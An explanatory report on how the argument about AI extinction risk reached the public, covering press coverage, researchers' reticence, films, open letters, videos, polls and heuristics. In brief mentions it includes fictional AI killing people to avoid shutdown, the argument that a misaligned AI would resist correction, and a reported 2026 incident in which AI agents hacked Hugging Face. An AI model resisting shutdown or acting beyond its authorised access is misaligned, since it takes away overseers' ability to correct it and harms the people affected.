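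A count on a University of Nottingham blog suggests that existential risk from AI was rarely in the news. *Reading risk in online news articles about artificial intelligence*, a student thesis, disagrees most directly, saying that the media often discuss it. The blog's search found about 200 articles on the subject in British newspapers between 2007 and 2023, roughly one a month for the whole national press. In all English-language news it found just over 2,000 since 2005, and the numbers rose noticeably only from around 2017. A search like this misses articles that describe the danger in other words, but it would have to miss a great many for the subject to have been common.

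Of the four explanations, this one has the best evidence, at least for newspapers. The evidence is weaker on what people took in, because none of these researchers asked readers what they remembered. The products may also have shaped the public's idea of AI more than the press did. A driver whose car keeps its own lane, for example, can see that AI is a useful tool without reading about it. This seems plausible, but the newspaper studies cannot test it.

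### Most AI researchers did not raise the subject

Journalists might have written more about extinction if AI researchers had talked about it. In *Facing AI extinction* (New Scientist, April 2023), Krueger gives an insider's account of why so few did. By 2012 the field had been through several cycles of hype and disappointment. Most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they replicated human intelligence, and had narrowed their ambitions to specific tasks such as autonomous driving. Researchers dismissed outsiders who warned of the danger as ignorant, although in Krueger's experience the researchers often did not know the arguments themselves. He had once assumed that his colleagues had good reasons not to worry, but after ten years in the field he decided that the main reasons were cultural and historical.

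This is one man's recollection, and he was arguing a case. It is also too sweeping for part of the field, since DeepMind (founded in 2010) and OpenAI (2015) both set out to build general AI. Critch and Krueger (2020) make a claim that is easier to check in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, where they write that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They suggest this was partly because computer scientists had no custom of writing about the possible harms of their work, and partly because researchers whose work was relevant usually explained it through smaller, present-day problems, which were more concrete. A student could therefore read a good deal about AI safety without learning that it had anything to do with extinction.

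Interviews provide better evidence of what researchers knew. In early 2022 Vael Gates, then at Stanford, interviewed 97 researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences. Gates remarks in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that most had not thought much about the future 50 or more years ahead, and most had not heard of AI alignment, the field that tries to prevent misalignment. In a later tally, 41 percent had heard of alignment and 76 percent had heard of the broader term "AI safety". Few of the people Gates wrote to agreed to take part, so these figures may not hold for the whole field.

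Unfamiliarity may have affected opinion too. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, which uses the same interviews, reports that researchers who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were slightly more sympathetic to the arguments for risk. Hearing the problem explained may have persuaded some of them, but people who find such arguments attractive may also be more likely to notice them.

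Leaders of the field knew the argument, but their scepticism gave them a reason not to spread it. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society, convened a panel of prominent researchers to consider AI's long-term future. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, report that the members reviewed earlier writing on the "intelligence explosion", the runaway process Good had described. The members were generally sceptical of it and of large-scale loss of control, though they saw value in more research on how complex systems behave. They also thought novels, films and futurists such as Ray Kurzweil had already made the public too interested in the subject. One group within the panel proposed telling people outside the field about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning attention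 to shorter-term challenges.

Later researchers were less dismissive of the risk than their public silence suggested. In the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, which Critch and Krueger quote, the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 percent. Forty-eight percent of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks.

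More outspoken researchers might not have changed what the public heard. In the American sample that Chuan and colleagues analysed, 29 percent of articles cited a scientist, while 65 percent cited someone from business.

### People who worried were wary of the press

Many of those who took the argument seriously preferred to explain it to researchers and donors. The Centre for Effective Altruism gives the clearest statement of their reasons. It is a charity that promotes effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. AI had become a large part of the movement's agenda. *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, a hostile account in Techdirt, notes that Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, made AI safety a priority in 2016. According to Techdirt, this looked like a sudden change of direction to outsiders because they did not know how long the movement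 had cared about extinction from AI.

Vaughan (2017), in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, explained why the Centre was sceptical of the mass media. He argued that a good channel can carry many ideas in depth, allows feedback, and reaches people in a setting where they might change their minds. A long conversation meets these criteria well, unlike a political quarrel on Twitter, which meets none of them. His cautionary example was "earning to give", the idea that some people can do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of their income. Philosophers had defended it with many qualifications, but newspapers reduced it to advice to save the world by working on Wall Street.

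Vaughan also feared that bad publicity would do lasting damage. He relied on a model that separates how much people know about an idea from how favourably they feel towards it. In this model, publicity that increases knowledge without sympathy brings in some supporters quickly, but it permanently puts off others who might have agreed after a better introduction. Vaughan was writing about effective altruism as a whole, but the model is an obvious fit for an argument with as many steps as the one about AI.

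The policy had influence well beyond one charity. In *Revisiting EA's media policy*, Arepo (2022) calls it the movement's de facto policy and reports hearing of at least one organisation that missed out on funding partly because it was too accommodating to the media. Arepo also recalls that a hostel for effective altruists in Blackpool turned away an Economist journalist at the door after a friend advised against talking to him. In the comments, Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, defends "don't talk to journalists" as a healthy norm because almost everyone he knew who had given interviews regretted it. Other commenters had been happy with their interviews. According to *Why we're getting the Fidelity Model wrong*, some people took Vaughan's reasoning as a reason to avoid social media too.

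Arepo mainly objects that the policy rested on anecdotes. A looser version of an idea can still do good, and Arepo's example is the animal rights movement, which departed from the philosopher Peter Singer's original argument but, in Arepo's view, still helped animals.

MIRI had a different reason to give public communication a lower priority. For years it concentrated on technical research, and while a technical solution seemed the best hope, a few gifted researchers would have been more useful to it than widespread public concern. Public communication and policy change became its "new top priority" only in 2024, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). By then its staff had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI.

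AI researchers also faced some pressure to stay silent. According to *AI Risk Skepticism*, senior researchers responded to a paper about deliberately malicious AI with concern about how it might affect the field's development and funding.

The people involved described their reluctance in writing at the time, but its effect is harder to judge. Vaughan's statement dates only from 2017, though Arepo suspects that the Centre had followed the policy unofficially for some time. The movement did promote Ord's *The Precipice*, though partly by handing out copies at its own conferences. Musk and Hawking followed no such policy and had a far larger audience than any institute, yet unprompted awareness stayed low. The caution may have mattered most after their warnings, when reporters needed the claim explained and many of the people best able to explain it preferred not to talk.

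### Films spread the claim without the argument

Many people probably first heard from films that AI might destroy humanity. To define loss of control for their study, Fast and Horvitz gave the examples of Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and the film *Ex Machina*. Good himself advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which a ship's computer kills astronauts after learning that they may disconnect it. Cinema audiences had therefore seen a machine resist being switched off long before 2014, but they had not seen a reason to think that real engineers might build one by accident.

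Films may have indirectly limited how many people met the argument, by making the subject embarrassing. Critch and Krueger list this among the causes of the shortage of technical work on it. Science fiction popularised the idea before many academics had studied it, and sensational news reports that drew on the films then deterred some academics. Krueger recalls colleagues dismissing outsiders' worries as science fiction, and *AI Risk Skepticism* lists "Terminator-like fantasies" among the labels critics have used.

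There is less evidence that newspapers treated AI as fiction. Science fiction was the main topic of only 15 of the 399 American articles that Chuan and colleagues analysed, and in the New York Times its association with AI peaked in the early 1990s. Boger and Lehmkuhl found that people, not robots, were the dominant subject of 818 images accompanying articles on AI in six German publications in 2019 and 2022–23. Films may still have made readers less willing to believe a warning once they heard it. But the evidence that films kept people from hearing the argument at all is mainly testimony from researchers about what put academics off.

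## What has spread the argument since then?

### ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023

ChatGPT, a chatbot OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, let ordinary people talk to an AI system that would attempt almost any written task. It made AI front-page news, so warnings about AI became news too, though using the chatbot did not in itself give people a reason to expect extinction. The Observatory's first reading, 7 percent, came only weeks after the release, so it is a rough measure of how many people named AI before ChatGPT could have had much effect.

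The first big warning came on 22 March 2023. In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, called on companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) report in *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that more than 50,000 people signed the letter in under two months. The Institute had approached hundreds of leading researchers before publication, and Struckman and Kupiec think those names made the letter famous.

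But many of the experts were not worried about extinction. Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Hardly any had expected a pause, and most did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter describe. Their worries included misinformation, job losses and the concentration of power. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi disagreed with almost every line. Several had signed just to make the public or regulators pay attention. The sample is small and the paper was not peer-reviewed, but it suggests that readers who took the signatures as evidence that experts feared extinction were partly mistaken.

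In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war. Hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures signed it, including the heads of the top American AI companies, as AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026) recounts. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of deep learning, left Google the same month so that he could speak freely about the danger. He put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026).

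All this publicity seems to have led few people to search for the topic online. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) judge the extinction statement the most successful attempt so far to win public and media attention for the risk. Yet they found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low up to 2025, through the pause letter, the statement and the 2023 government summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

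Trippenbach and colleagues were arguing that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction, so the result suited their argument. It also depends on one search phrase, and someone alarmed by Hinton might have searched for his name instead, or read the article and felt no need to search.

### A scenario, a book and the videos

Two publications in 2025 were aimed at a wider audience than earlier writing on the subject. They were *AI 2027*, a forecast told as a story by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares whose title states its conclusion. *AI 2027* reached its largest measured audience through a YouTube film by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity in the effective altruism movement. The charity hoped for 15,000 to 50,000 views, and the film had 8.9 million by December 2025. Its second film, about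 an episode of misbehavior by Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, had 2.7 million.

People watched the first film for 1.4 million hours in total, or about nine minutes per view, which is long enough to hear several steps of an argument. Matt Reardon, a critic whom 80,000 Hours cites, complained that the film mostly did not make one. The charity thinks the story was one reason people kept watching. It also credits the topic, since the BBC World Service and another YouTube channel had unusual success with videos about *AI 2027*. So the 2025 project with the best-measured reach may have given many viewers a vivid picture of catastrophe without the reasons for expecting one.

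The book and the main documentary had less effect than their makers wanted. In September 2026, a year after the book was published, Soares told the Wall Street Journal that the message "never broke containment until now". Daniel Roher, who had won an Oscar for an earlier film, released *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* in March 2026 to a mixed reception. He told the Journal he had expected it to have a bigger impact. The Hindustan Times also ran the report, as *America's great AI freakout has begun*. Netflix was due to release Roher's film the following week, when the subject was already in the news.

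An essay posted on X in February 2026, "Something Big is Happening", may have reached more people than either. According to *Peak AI Panic is Back* (2026), a personal blog post, the essay spread alarm from AI developers in the San Francisco area to people who had been fairly indifferent, and a Wall Street Journal columnist spent much of a column paraphrasing it. One blogger's impression is weak evidence of the essay's reach, and the people it alarmed about AI may not have been worried about extinction.

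### What a minute of attention costs

Because YouTube publishes view counts, video is the only medium whose cost-effectiveness anyone has estimated in detail. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) compared the best-known makers of videos about AI risk. For each channel, they multiplied the number of views by the length of the videos and the share of each video that people watched, assuming 33 percent if the maker had not supplied a figure. They weighted the result by how influential the audience is, how well the video conveys an important message, and how closely that message matches what the funder wants to say. They then divided by the cost, including a fair wage for makers who had worked unpaid.

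They concluded that a dollar spent on a good channel buys 150 to 300 "quality-adjusted viewer minutes". Videos of 5 to 30 minutes did better than long podcasts or very short clips. They estimated that promoting an existing video on YouTube buys about 8 minutes per dollar, roughly the same as a Super Bowl advert.

| What a dollar pays for | Viewer minutes per dollar | Weighted for quality? |
|---|---|---|
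| *AI 2027* film (80,000 Hours) | about 525 | No |
| Film about Grok (80,000 Hours) | about 145 | No |
| A good channel (Abramovitch and Chen) | 150–300 | Yes |
| Paying people the world's average wage to watch | 10 | No |
| Promoting an existing video on YouTube | 8 | No |
| A Super Bowl advert | 8, or 24 for a richer audience | Both |

The figures for the two films are the hours watched divided by the total costs that 80,000 Hours reports, about $160,000 and $174,000 including staff time. The figures for adverts exclude production costs.

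The comparison depends heavily on the weights. Robert Miles, an early maker of videos about AI safety, had about 31.6 million viewer minutes for an estimated $1 million, or 32 minutes per dollar. That is only four times as good as an advert. The weight of 12 that Abramovitch and Chen gave his audience raises the figure to about 380. They gave it a high weight because everyone among the roughly 50 people Abramovitch asked about such channels named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of him. But a channel that recruits researchers is not necessarily good at informing the public. Someone who only wants the public to know the argument has good reason to ignore that weight, and without it the advantage over advertising is much smaller.

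Some of the data were also wrong or disputed. Michaël Trazzi, one of the video makers, objected that his minutes were too low by a factor of ten and his costs too high. His own figures gave 389 minutes per dollar instead of 18. Abramovitch accepted that the data probably contained mistakes but stood by the costs, because leaving out unpaid work would make any new channel look cheap. Trazzi also pointed out that the views attributed to one podcast were for its owner's whole channel, and that most of them came from three films about killer drones and nuclear war.

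Mox, which planned a fellowship for twenty new video makers, advertised about 120 viewer minutes per dollar. Chen's organisation had been considering running such a fellowship at Mox, so this figure is hardly independent confirmation.

None of these estimates gives the cost of informing one person. 80,000 Hours says it has no good data on who watches its films or whether watching them changes what people do. It guesses that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website, a range so wide that the low price per hour is weak evidence that the films are cost-effective.

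### The news of 2026

Until July 2026, journalists covering the risk mostly had opinions to report. That month they had events to report too. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. According to Lichtenberg, the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic.

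On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a thread on X. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself, and wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, publicly agreed and put the chance above 10 percent within ten years. Both men said current models do not threaten extinction.

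The thread had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post had 6.1 million when he left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, and Mrinank Sharma's had about 1 million when he left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril. These are Lichtenberg's figures. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), puts Coxon's total at 169 million by 13 September. A view on X means only that the post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several.

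Wikipedia readership and book sales are more convincing signs of interest than the view counts. The Wikipedia article on existential risk from AI had more than ten times its usual readership, a record for the page, and Soares's publisher told him that he had sold more books in one day than he usually does in a week, according to the Hindustan Times reprint. People who open an encyclopedia article or buy a book are looking for reasons, so these figures are the best evidence that some of the public looked into the argument behind the claim.

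Google searches for "will AI kill us all" rose by more than 5,000 percent from August to September, according to Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?*, which also includes an analysis by the makers of a learning app. The increase is less impressive than it sounds, because searches for a rare phrase can rise fiftyfold and still be rare.

Coxon gave television interviews on the day he resigned, and Fortune (2026) suggested that his might be the first AI warning to become truly mainstream. The comedian Jimmy Kimmel, the actor Matt Damon and the singer Sheryl Crow spoke about the warning. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes how Molly Kinder stopped dead in the street after taking her children to school, because she was reading posts from AI insiders warning of extinction.

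Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay in favour of deliberately slowing the growth of AI's capabilities. SmarterArticles reports that Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed it. According to paddo, Amodei also said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The essay came so soon after Coxon's thread that nobody can separate their effects on the public.

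Lichtenberg offers two explanations for why Coxon succeeded where Leike and Sharma had not, and does not think Coxon's argument was better. The first is that Americans had turned against data centres, the huge buildings full of computers that AI requires. Polls showed majority opposition for the first time in February and March 2026, and by September 64 percent said it was not a good thing to build them rapidly. People who already resented the industry were more ready to believe the worst of it. The second is an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whatever the evidence. A cascade can start by accident, for example when an early post happens to reach a few popular accounts, and it can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one.

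Both explanations are plausible, and a single case cannot show how much each contributed. One problem with the data-centre explanation is that many opponents were thinking of their electricity bills (77 percent worried about rising rates), which have nothing to do with extinction. Two other differences may have mattered as much. Coxon could point to a hacking incident that had already happened, and colleagues still at Anthropic backed him within a day or so.

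The thread reached many people but contained only part of the argument. In the passages quoted by the International Business Times, Coxon wrote that companies were racing towards superhuman systems, and that such systems would be able to hack anything and acquire real power. These passages cover roughly the first and last of the four steps, but not how a system might come to have goals its makers never intended or why it would resist correction.

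### Which of these raised awareness?

No study isolates a cause of the argument's spread, but the Observatory's surveys show which events came early enough to have affected each survey result. The margins below use the same formula as before.

| Between surveys | Change in share naming AI | Main events in between |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 – April 2023 | +5 points (±5) | ChatGPT's growing popularity, the pause letter |
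| April 2023 – April 2024 | +3 points (±5.5) | Hinton's departure, the extinction statement, the Bletchley Park summit |
| April 2024 – December 2025 | +9 points (±6) | Leike's resignation, *AI 2027*, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 80,000 Hours films |
| December 2025 – end of August 2026 | +10 points (±7) | "Something Big is Happening", *The AI Doc*, opposition to data centres, the hacking incident, the employees' letter |

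Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay came after the last survey, so they did not contribute to the rise to 34 percent. The extinction statement had the widest coverage of any warning at the time, yet it was published in the only period when awareness may not have risen. Either its effect had faded by the following April, or a burst of headlines does little to make people think of AI when asked about extinction.

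The film about *AI 2027* reached too few people to have raised awareness much on its own. The United States has about 270 million adults, so even if every one of the 8.9 million views came from a different American who named AI as a result, the film would account for only about 3 of the 9 percentage points gained by December 2025. Many viewers lived elsewhere, watched twice or already knew of the risk. The same holds for any single video, though view counts don't capture what viewers tell their friends.

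The Existential Risk Observatory's own report attributes the latest rise to faster progress in AI and to what it calls the "rogue AI summer", with the media attention that came with it. It presents this as a personal feeling. The dates are consistent with this explanation, but also with the February essay or the anger over data centres being the cause. No survey took place between December and August, so the rise could have happened before July. Asking participants where they had heard that AI might cause extinction would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

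The share of participants naming AI had risen to 24 percent by December 2025, even though Trippenbach and colleagues had reported a month earlier that almost nobody searched for "AI extinction". Most people probably picked up the claim in passing, from a headline or a friend, and were not curious enough to look into it. The Observatory's participants are probably also more interested in AI than other people are, which would help explain the gap. The surge in Wikipedia readers in September 2026 suggests that more people became curious later, at least for a few days.

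The September warnings may have changed public opinion less than the amount of coverage suggests. SmarterArticles writes that they "did move the numbers" and cites the Politico poll of mid-September, but that poll has no earlier result for the same question. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked a broader question in late September and found that 53 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. This is only weak evidence, because people could have become more worried about extinction without changing their minds about daily life.

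### Whom people believe

The heads of AI companies get attention when they warn about their own products, but few people trust them. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in these leaders, and 3 percent had a lot. Still, SmarterArticles reports that about half the respondents in the Politico poll thought the AI leaders issuing warnings believed what they were saying. Together, the polls imply that at least about a quarter of Americans distrust these leaders but think their warnings are sincere. This is reasonable, since a person can believe that an executive is frightened and also that he will put profit first.

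The warning is hard to convey partly because it does not match what most users see. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a public that finds AI only modestly useful, like a better search engine, and builders who fear it could destroy humanity. These users have to rely largely on insiders' word about the danger, so it matters a great deal who those insiders are.

Coxon wrote that the fear was not a marketing stunt, and somebody who resigns has less to gain from exaggerating a product's power than somebody who sells it. But allies of the Trump administration and of the technology industry suggested that non-profits concerned with AI risk had worked with him on his exit to win favourable regulation. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that he had consulted others who had left AI companies, but that the decision was his own. Hubinger's agreement counts for more on this point, because he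 still works at Anthropic and told the public that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The 74 percent figure does not measure whether people trust researchers and former employees more than company heads.

Politicians on both sides took up the warning. Within about two days the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, on the left, was already working on legislation to pause AI development, according to Lichtenberg. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction and later called such fears a hoax.

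Voters divide by party too. In the ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH. The same poll also found a 16-point gap on whether AI is bad for society, so extinction doesn't appear to divide the parties more than AI in general does. The gap on extinction may reflect Republicans liking AI better overall, rather than Trump's remarks.

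Many people probably heard the warning from someone they knew. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research going back to the 1940s that found voters were influenced mainly by respected people in their own communities, and the same seems to have happened with this warning. At a Bible study group in Miami, the congregation questioned its minister, Christopher Benek, who had written a guide to AI for church leaders. Two parents at a school hockey match in New Jersey asked their congressman, Josh Gottheimer, what was going on. Patrece Lucas, a mental health counsellor in Detroit, sent Coxon's CNN interview to her group chats. She told the Wall Street Journal that a few friends agreed with her, while others thought she was "the weird friend" and did not understand or believe it.

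## Why do people who hear the argument often doubt it or set it aside?

When Patrece Lucas sent Coxon's interview to her friends, some of them did not believe it. Many people doubt the argument for reasons they can state and defend, and some of them build AI systems for a living. A psychologist might also attribute doubt to the mental shortcuts people use to judge a danger without working through the evidence. Such a shortcut can explain why somebody holds an opinion without showing that the opinion is wrong, and the same shortcuts can make people more frightened than they should be.

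Most of the evidence on these mental habits comes from studies of other subjects, such as nuclear power, number puzzles and essays about one's own death. The affect heuristic is the only one that has been measured directly in opinions about AI, and that evidence is correlational.

### Liking a technology makes it seem safer

The affect heuristic is a shortcut in which people judge something by affect, the psychological term for the feeling that it is good or bad. To judge how risky nuclear power is, a person could compare accident records and think about waste, but it is easier to answer from how they feel about nuclear power. If they judge its usefulness from the same feeling, good news about the benefits makes the risks seem smaller, even if the news contains nothing about risk.

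Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested the idea on just over 200 students at the University of Oregon. The students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text had not mentioned any.

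Many students did not react this way. The texts changed the intended rating only half the time. When they did, the other rating shifted as predicted in 45 percent of cases and in the opposite direction in 23 percent.

In a second experiment, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. Some had only about five seconds for each rating, and the link between high benefit and low risk was stronger among them. Their average correlation for an item was −0.37, compared with −0.12 among students who could take their time (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 none). This is consistent with people relying on feeling when they have no time to think.

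The main experiment has held up fairly well. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated it with the same texts and 1,552 people in the US and Britain. Reading about a technology's benefits lowered its perceived risk by about 0.6 points out of ten, but reading that the benefits were small did not raise it. The paper adds that neither experiment proves that feeling is the cause. People may simply take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

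A driver whose car automatically brakes in time for a pedestrian has seen a benefit of AI, and might therefore think AI in general is less dangerous. This is partly reasonable, because automatic braking does reduce risk, but it would be a mistake to draw the same conclusion about a general AI that makes long-range plans. If the effect were about as large as in the replication, it could sway someone who was undecided, but would be unlikely to reassure someone who was very afraid of AI.

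The nearest measurement on AI itself is in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, for which Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. Each person rated 15 statements, from a pool of 71, about what AI might do within ten years. People who saw more benefit in AI tended to see less risk, with a correlation of −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the experts.

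The affect heuristic could explain this, but so could people having thought about AI and concluded that it is both useful and safe. The ratings of individual statements, which run from −100 (very unlikely, low risk or useless) to +100 (very likely, high risk or useful), make the pattern even harder to interpret.

| Within ten years, AI … | Likelihood: public / experts | Personal risk: public / experts | Benefit: public / experts |
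|---|---|---|---|
| drives cars independently | +69 / +60 | +36 / −11 | +22 / +55 |
| destroys many jobs | +46 / +57 | +49 / +46 | −14 / +13 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18 / −24 | +57 / +44 | −24 / −33 |
| destroys humanity | −20 / −76 | +42 / +31 | −29 / −76 |

The public rated self-driving cars as both useful and fairly risky, so they may reassure fewer people about AI than the affect heuristic suggests. Driver assistance, which leaves a person in charge, may reassure more. Brauner and colleagues also acknowledge that the ratings are more impressions than calculations. People rated the destruction of humanity as a lower personal risk than loss of control, perhaps because they thought it less likely.

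### Self-driving trucks and the *Terminator*

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. Tversky and Kahneman, who named this habit availability in 1973, found that most people think K is more often the first letter of an English word than the third. K is actually more often the third letter, but words that begin with K are easier to recall.

If people judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind, an AI catastrophe should seem unlikely, because nobody can remember one. Job losses and chatbots that harm teenagers come to mind more readily. Trippenbach and colleagues use this principle, called availability, to explain why the public reacted so strongly to reports of suicides linked to chatbots. They borrowed it from research on other subjects and did not test it on AI.

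In October 2026, the Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, for a report on an AP-NORC Center poll. The report appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Theusch's main worry was losing his job. He could picture "a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" running up and down the interstate near his home. Then he brought up *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it.

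He pictured the trucks on a road he knows, doing work he does, but his image of the end of humanity came from a 1980s film. The availability heuristic alone would predict that such a vivid film makes the catastrophe seem more likely. Trippenbach and colleagues fear that it also makes the catastrophe seem less likely, because killer robots and charismatic heroes lead audiences to think of an AI takeover as fiction, like superhero villains. Both effects are plausible, and the same person could find the danger easy to imagine but slightly embarrassing to take seriously. The evidence for either effect is anecdotal.

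Theusch said he did not know where AI would end up, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He did not dismiss the film's story, but someone who feels that way has a reason to set the subject aside without deciding that the argument is wrong.

### Growth that is hard to picture

Suppose something doubles every six months. After one year it is four times its original size, a gain of three. Someone who expects the same gain each year will predict that it reaches ten times its original size after three years, but it will reach 64 times. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people pollution figures that rose this way and asked them to continue the series. Most guessed far too low. Trippenbach and colleagues cite later work in which highly educated people made the same kind of mistake, even when they knew about it beforehand.

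They argue that this makes forecasts such as *AI 2027* feel unrealistic, because these forecasts depend on AI systems speeding up the development of better ones. Here too they apply a finding from other subjects, and it holds for AI only if progress compounds for years. A person who expects progress to slow down may be thinking of the cost of computers, or of the many other trends that grew exponentially for a while and then stopped.

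The tendency to underestimate growth also affects only part of the argument. It might lead someone to put off worrying, but it gives no reason to reject the claim that a general AI with the wrong goals would resist correction. Such a system could be as dangerous in 2060 as in 2030, although people would have longer to prepare for it.

### Thoughts of death

Campaigners also suggest that people shut out warnings of extinction because they cannot bear to think about dying. Trippenbach and colleagues rely on terror management theory, according to which people made anxious by reminders of death protect themselves by holding more tightly to their culture's values and beliefs. By this reasoning, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would catch people's attention but lead most of them to dismiss the warning. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that much of the population "may be constitutionally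 incapable of engaging with" the risk.

That goes much further than the evidence allows. In a well-known 1994 experiment, people who had just thought about their own death defended their culture more strongly afterwards, for instance by favouring a writer who praised their country over one who criticised it. Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019), in *Many Labs 4*, tried to reproduce the result in 21 laboratories with 2,220 participants. Some laboratories followed a procedure that the original researchers had advised on and others designed their own, but neither approach produced the effect. Klein and colleagues conclude that the original finding either was a false positive or depends on conditions that nobody yet understands or that no longer exist. *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (2020) reanalysed the same data and also found evidence against the effect.

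One long-standing critic of the theory still believes in the effect because his own laboratory has reproduced it more than a dozen times. There is also better evidence for another part of the theory. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, had more than 3,400 people in 11 countries write about either their own death or dental pain. Some then filled in the missing letters of words such as "COFF_ _", which can become "coffee" or "coffin". Those who had written about death produced more death-related words. This suggests that writing about death can bring it to mind, but Rife and colleagues did not test whether people then cling to their existing beliefs, the step the campaigners rely on.

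Trippenbach and colleagues count *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, among the films that mobilised the public, even though it showed mass death. They attribute this exception to memories of the Second World War and pictures of Hiroshima, which made nuclear war easy to relate to. If they are right, people struggle with an AI catastrophe because it is hard to picture, not because it is deadly.

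### How people judge extinction

People can believe that extinction is possible without seeing it as uniquely bad. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked about 2,500 people in Britain and the US to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills most of humanity but allows recovery, and one that kills everyone. Participants agreed that people should try to prevent extinction. But most thought that going from no catastrophe to near-extinction was worse than going from near-extinction to extinction.

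People who don't see extinction as uniquely bad seem to think mainly of the deaths and suffering, and overlook the generations who would never live. More study participants judged extinction uniquely bad when researchers prompted them to consider long-term consequences, or told them that humanity would otherwise have had a wonderful future.

The questions were about catastrophes in general, not AI. They help explain why someone might rank the risk alongside other disasters, but not why someone would doubt that AI could cause one. The common answer is also not obviously wrong. Philosophers disagree about how much it matters that future people never come to exist, and someone who cares mostly about people already alive has a consistent position.

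### Andrew Ng's objection

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist known for his online courses on AI, replied to the extinction statement about a week after it came out. In his open letter *Existential Risk?* (Ng, 2023), he wrote that he respected Bengio and Hinton, who had signed the statement, but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He accepted that AI brings bias, inaccurate answers, lost jobs and concentrated power, then listed its benefits, including saving lives in hospitals and making cars safer.

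Ng gives arguments for his view, so it would be unfair to put it down to the affect heuristic alone, with safer cars making extinction seem less likely. He agrees with the investor Marc Andreessen that new technologies have repeatedly set off moral panics. People once feared that lifts would cause brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies. Musk, Bill Gates and Hawking had warned of existential risk from AI about ten years before the alarm of 2023. The new alarm felt similar to Ng, though he admitted that it was more intense and had the support of prominent scientists.

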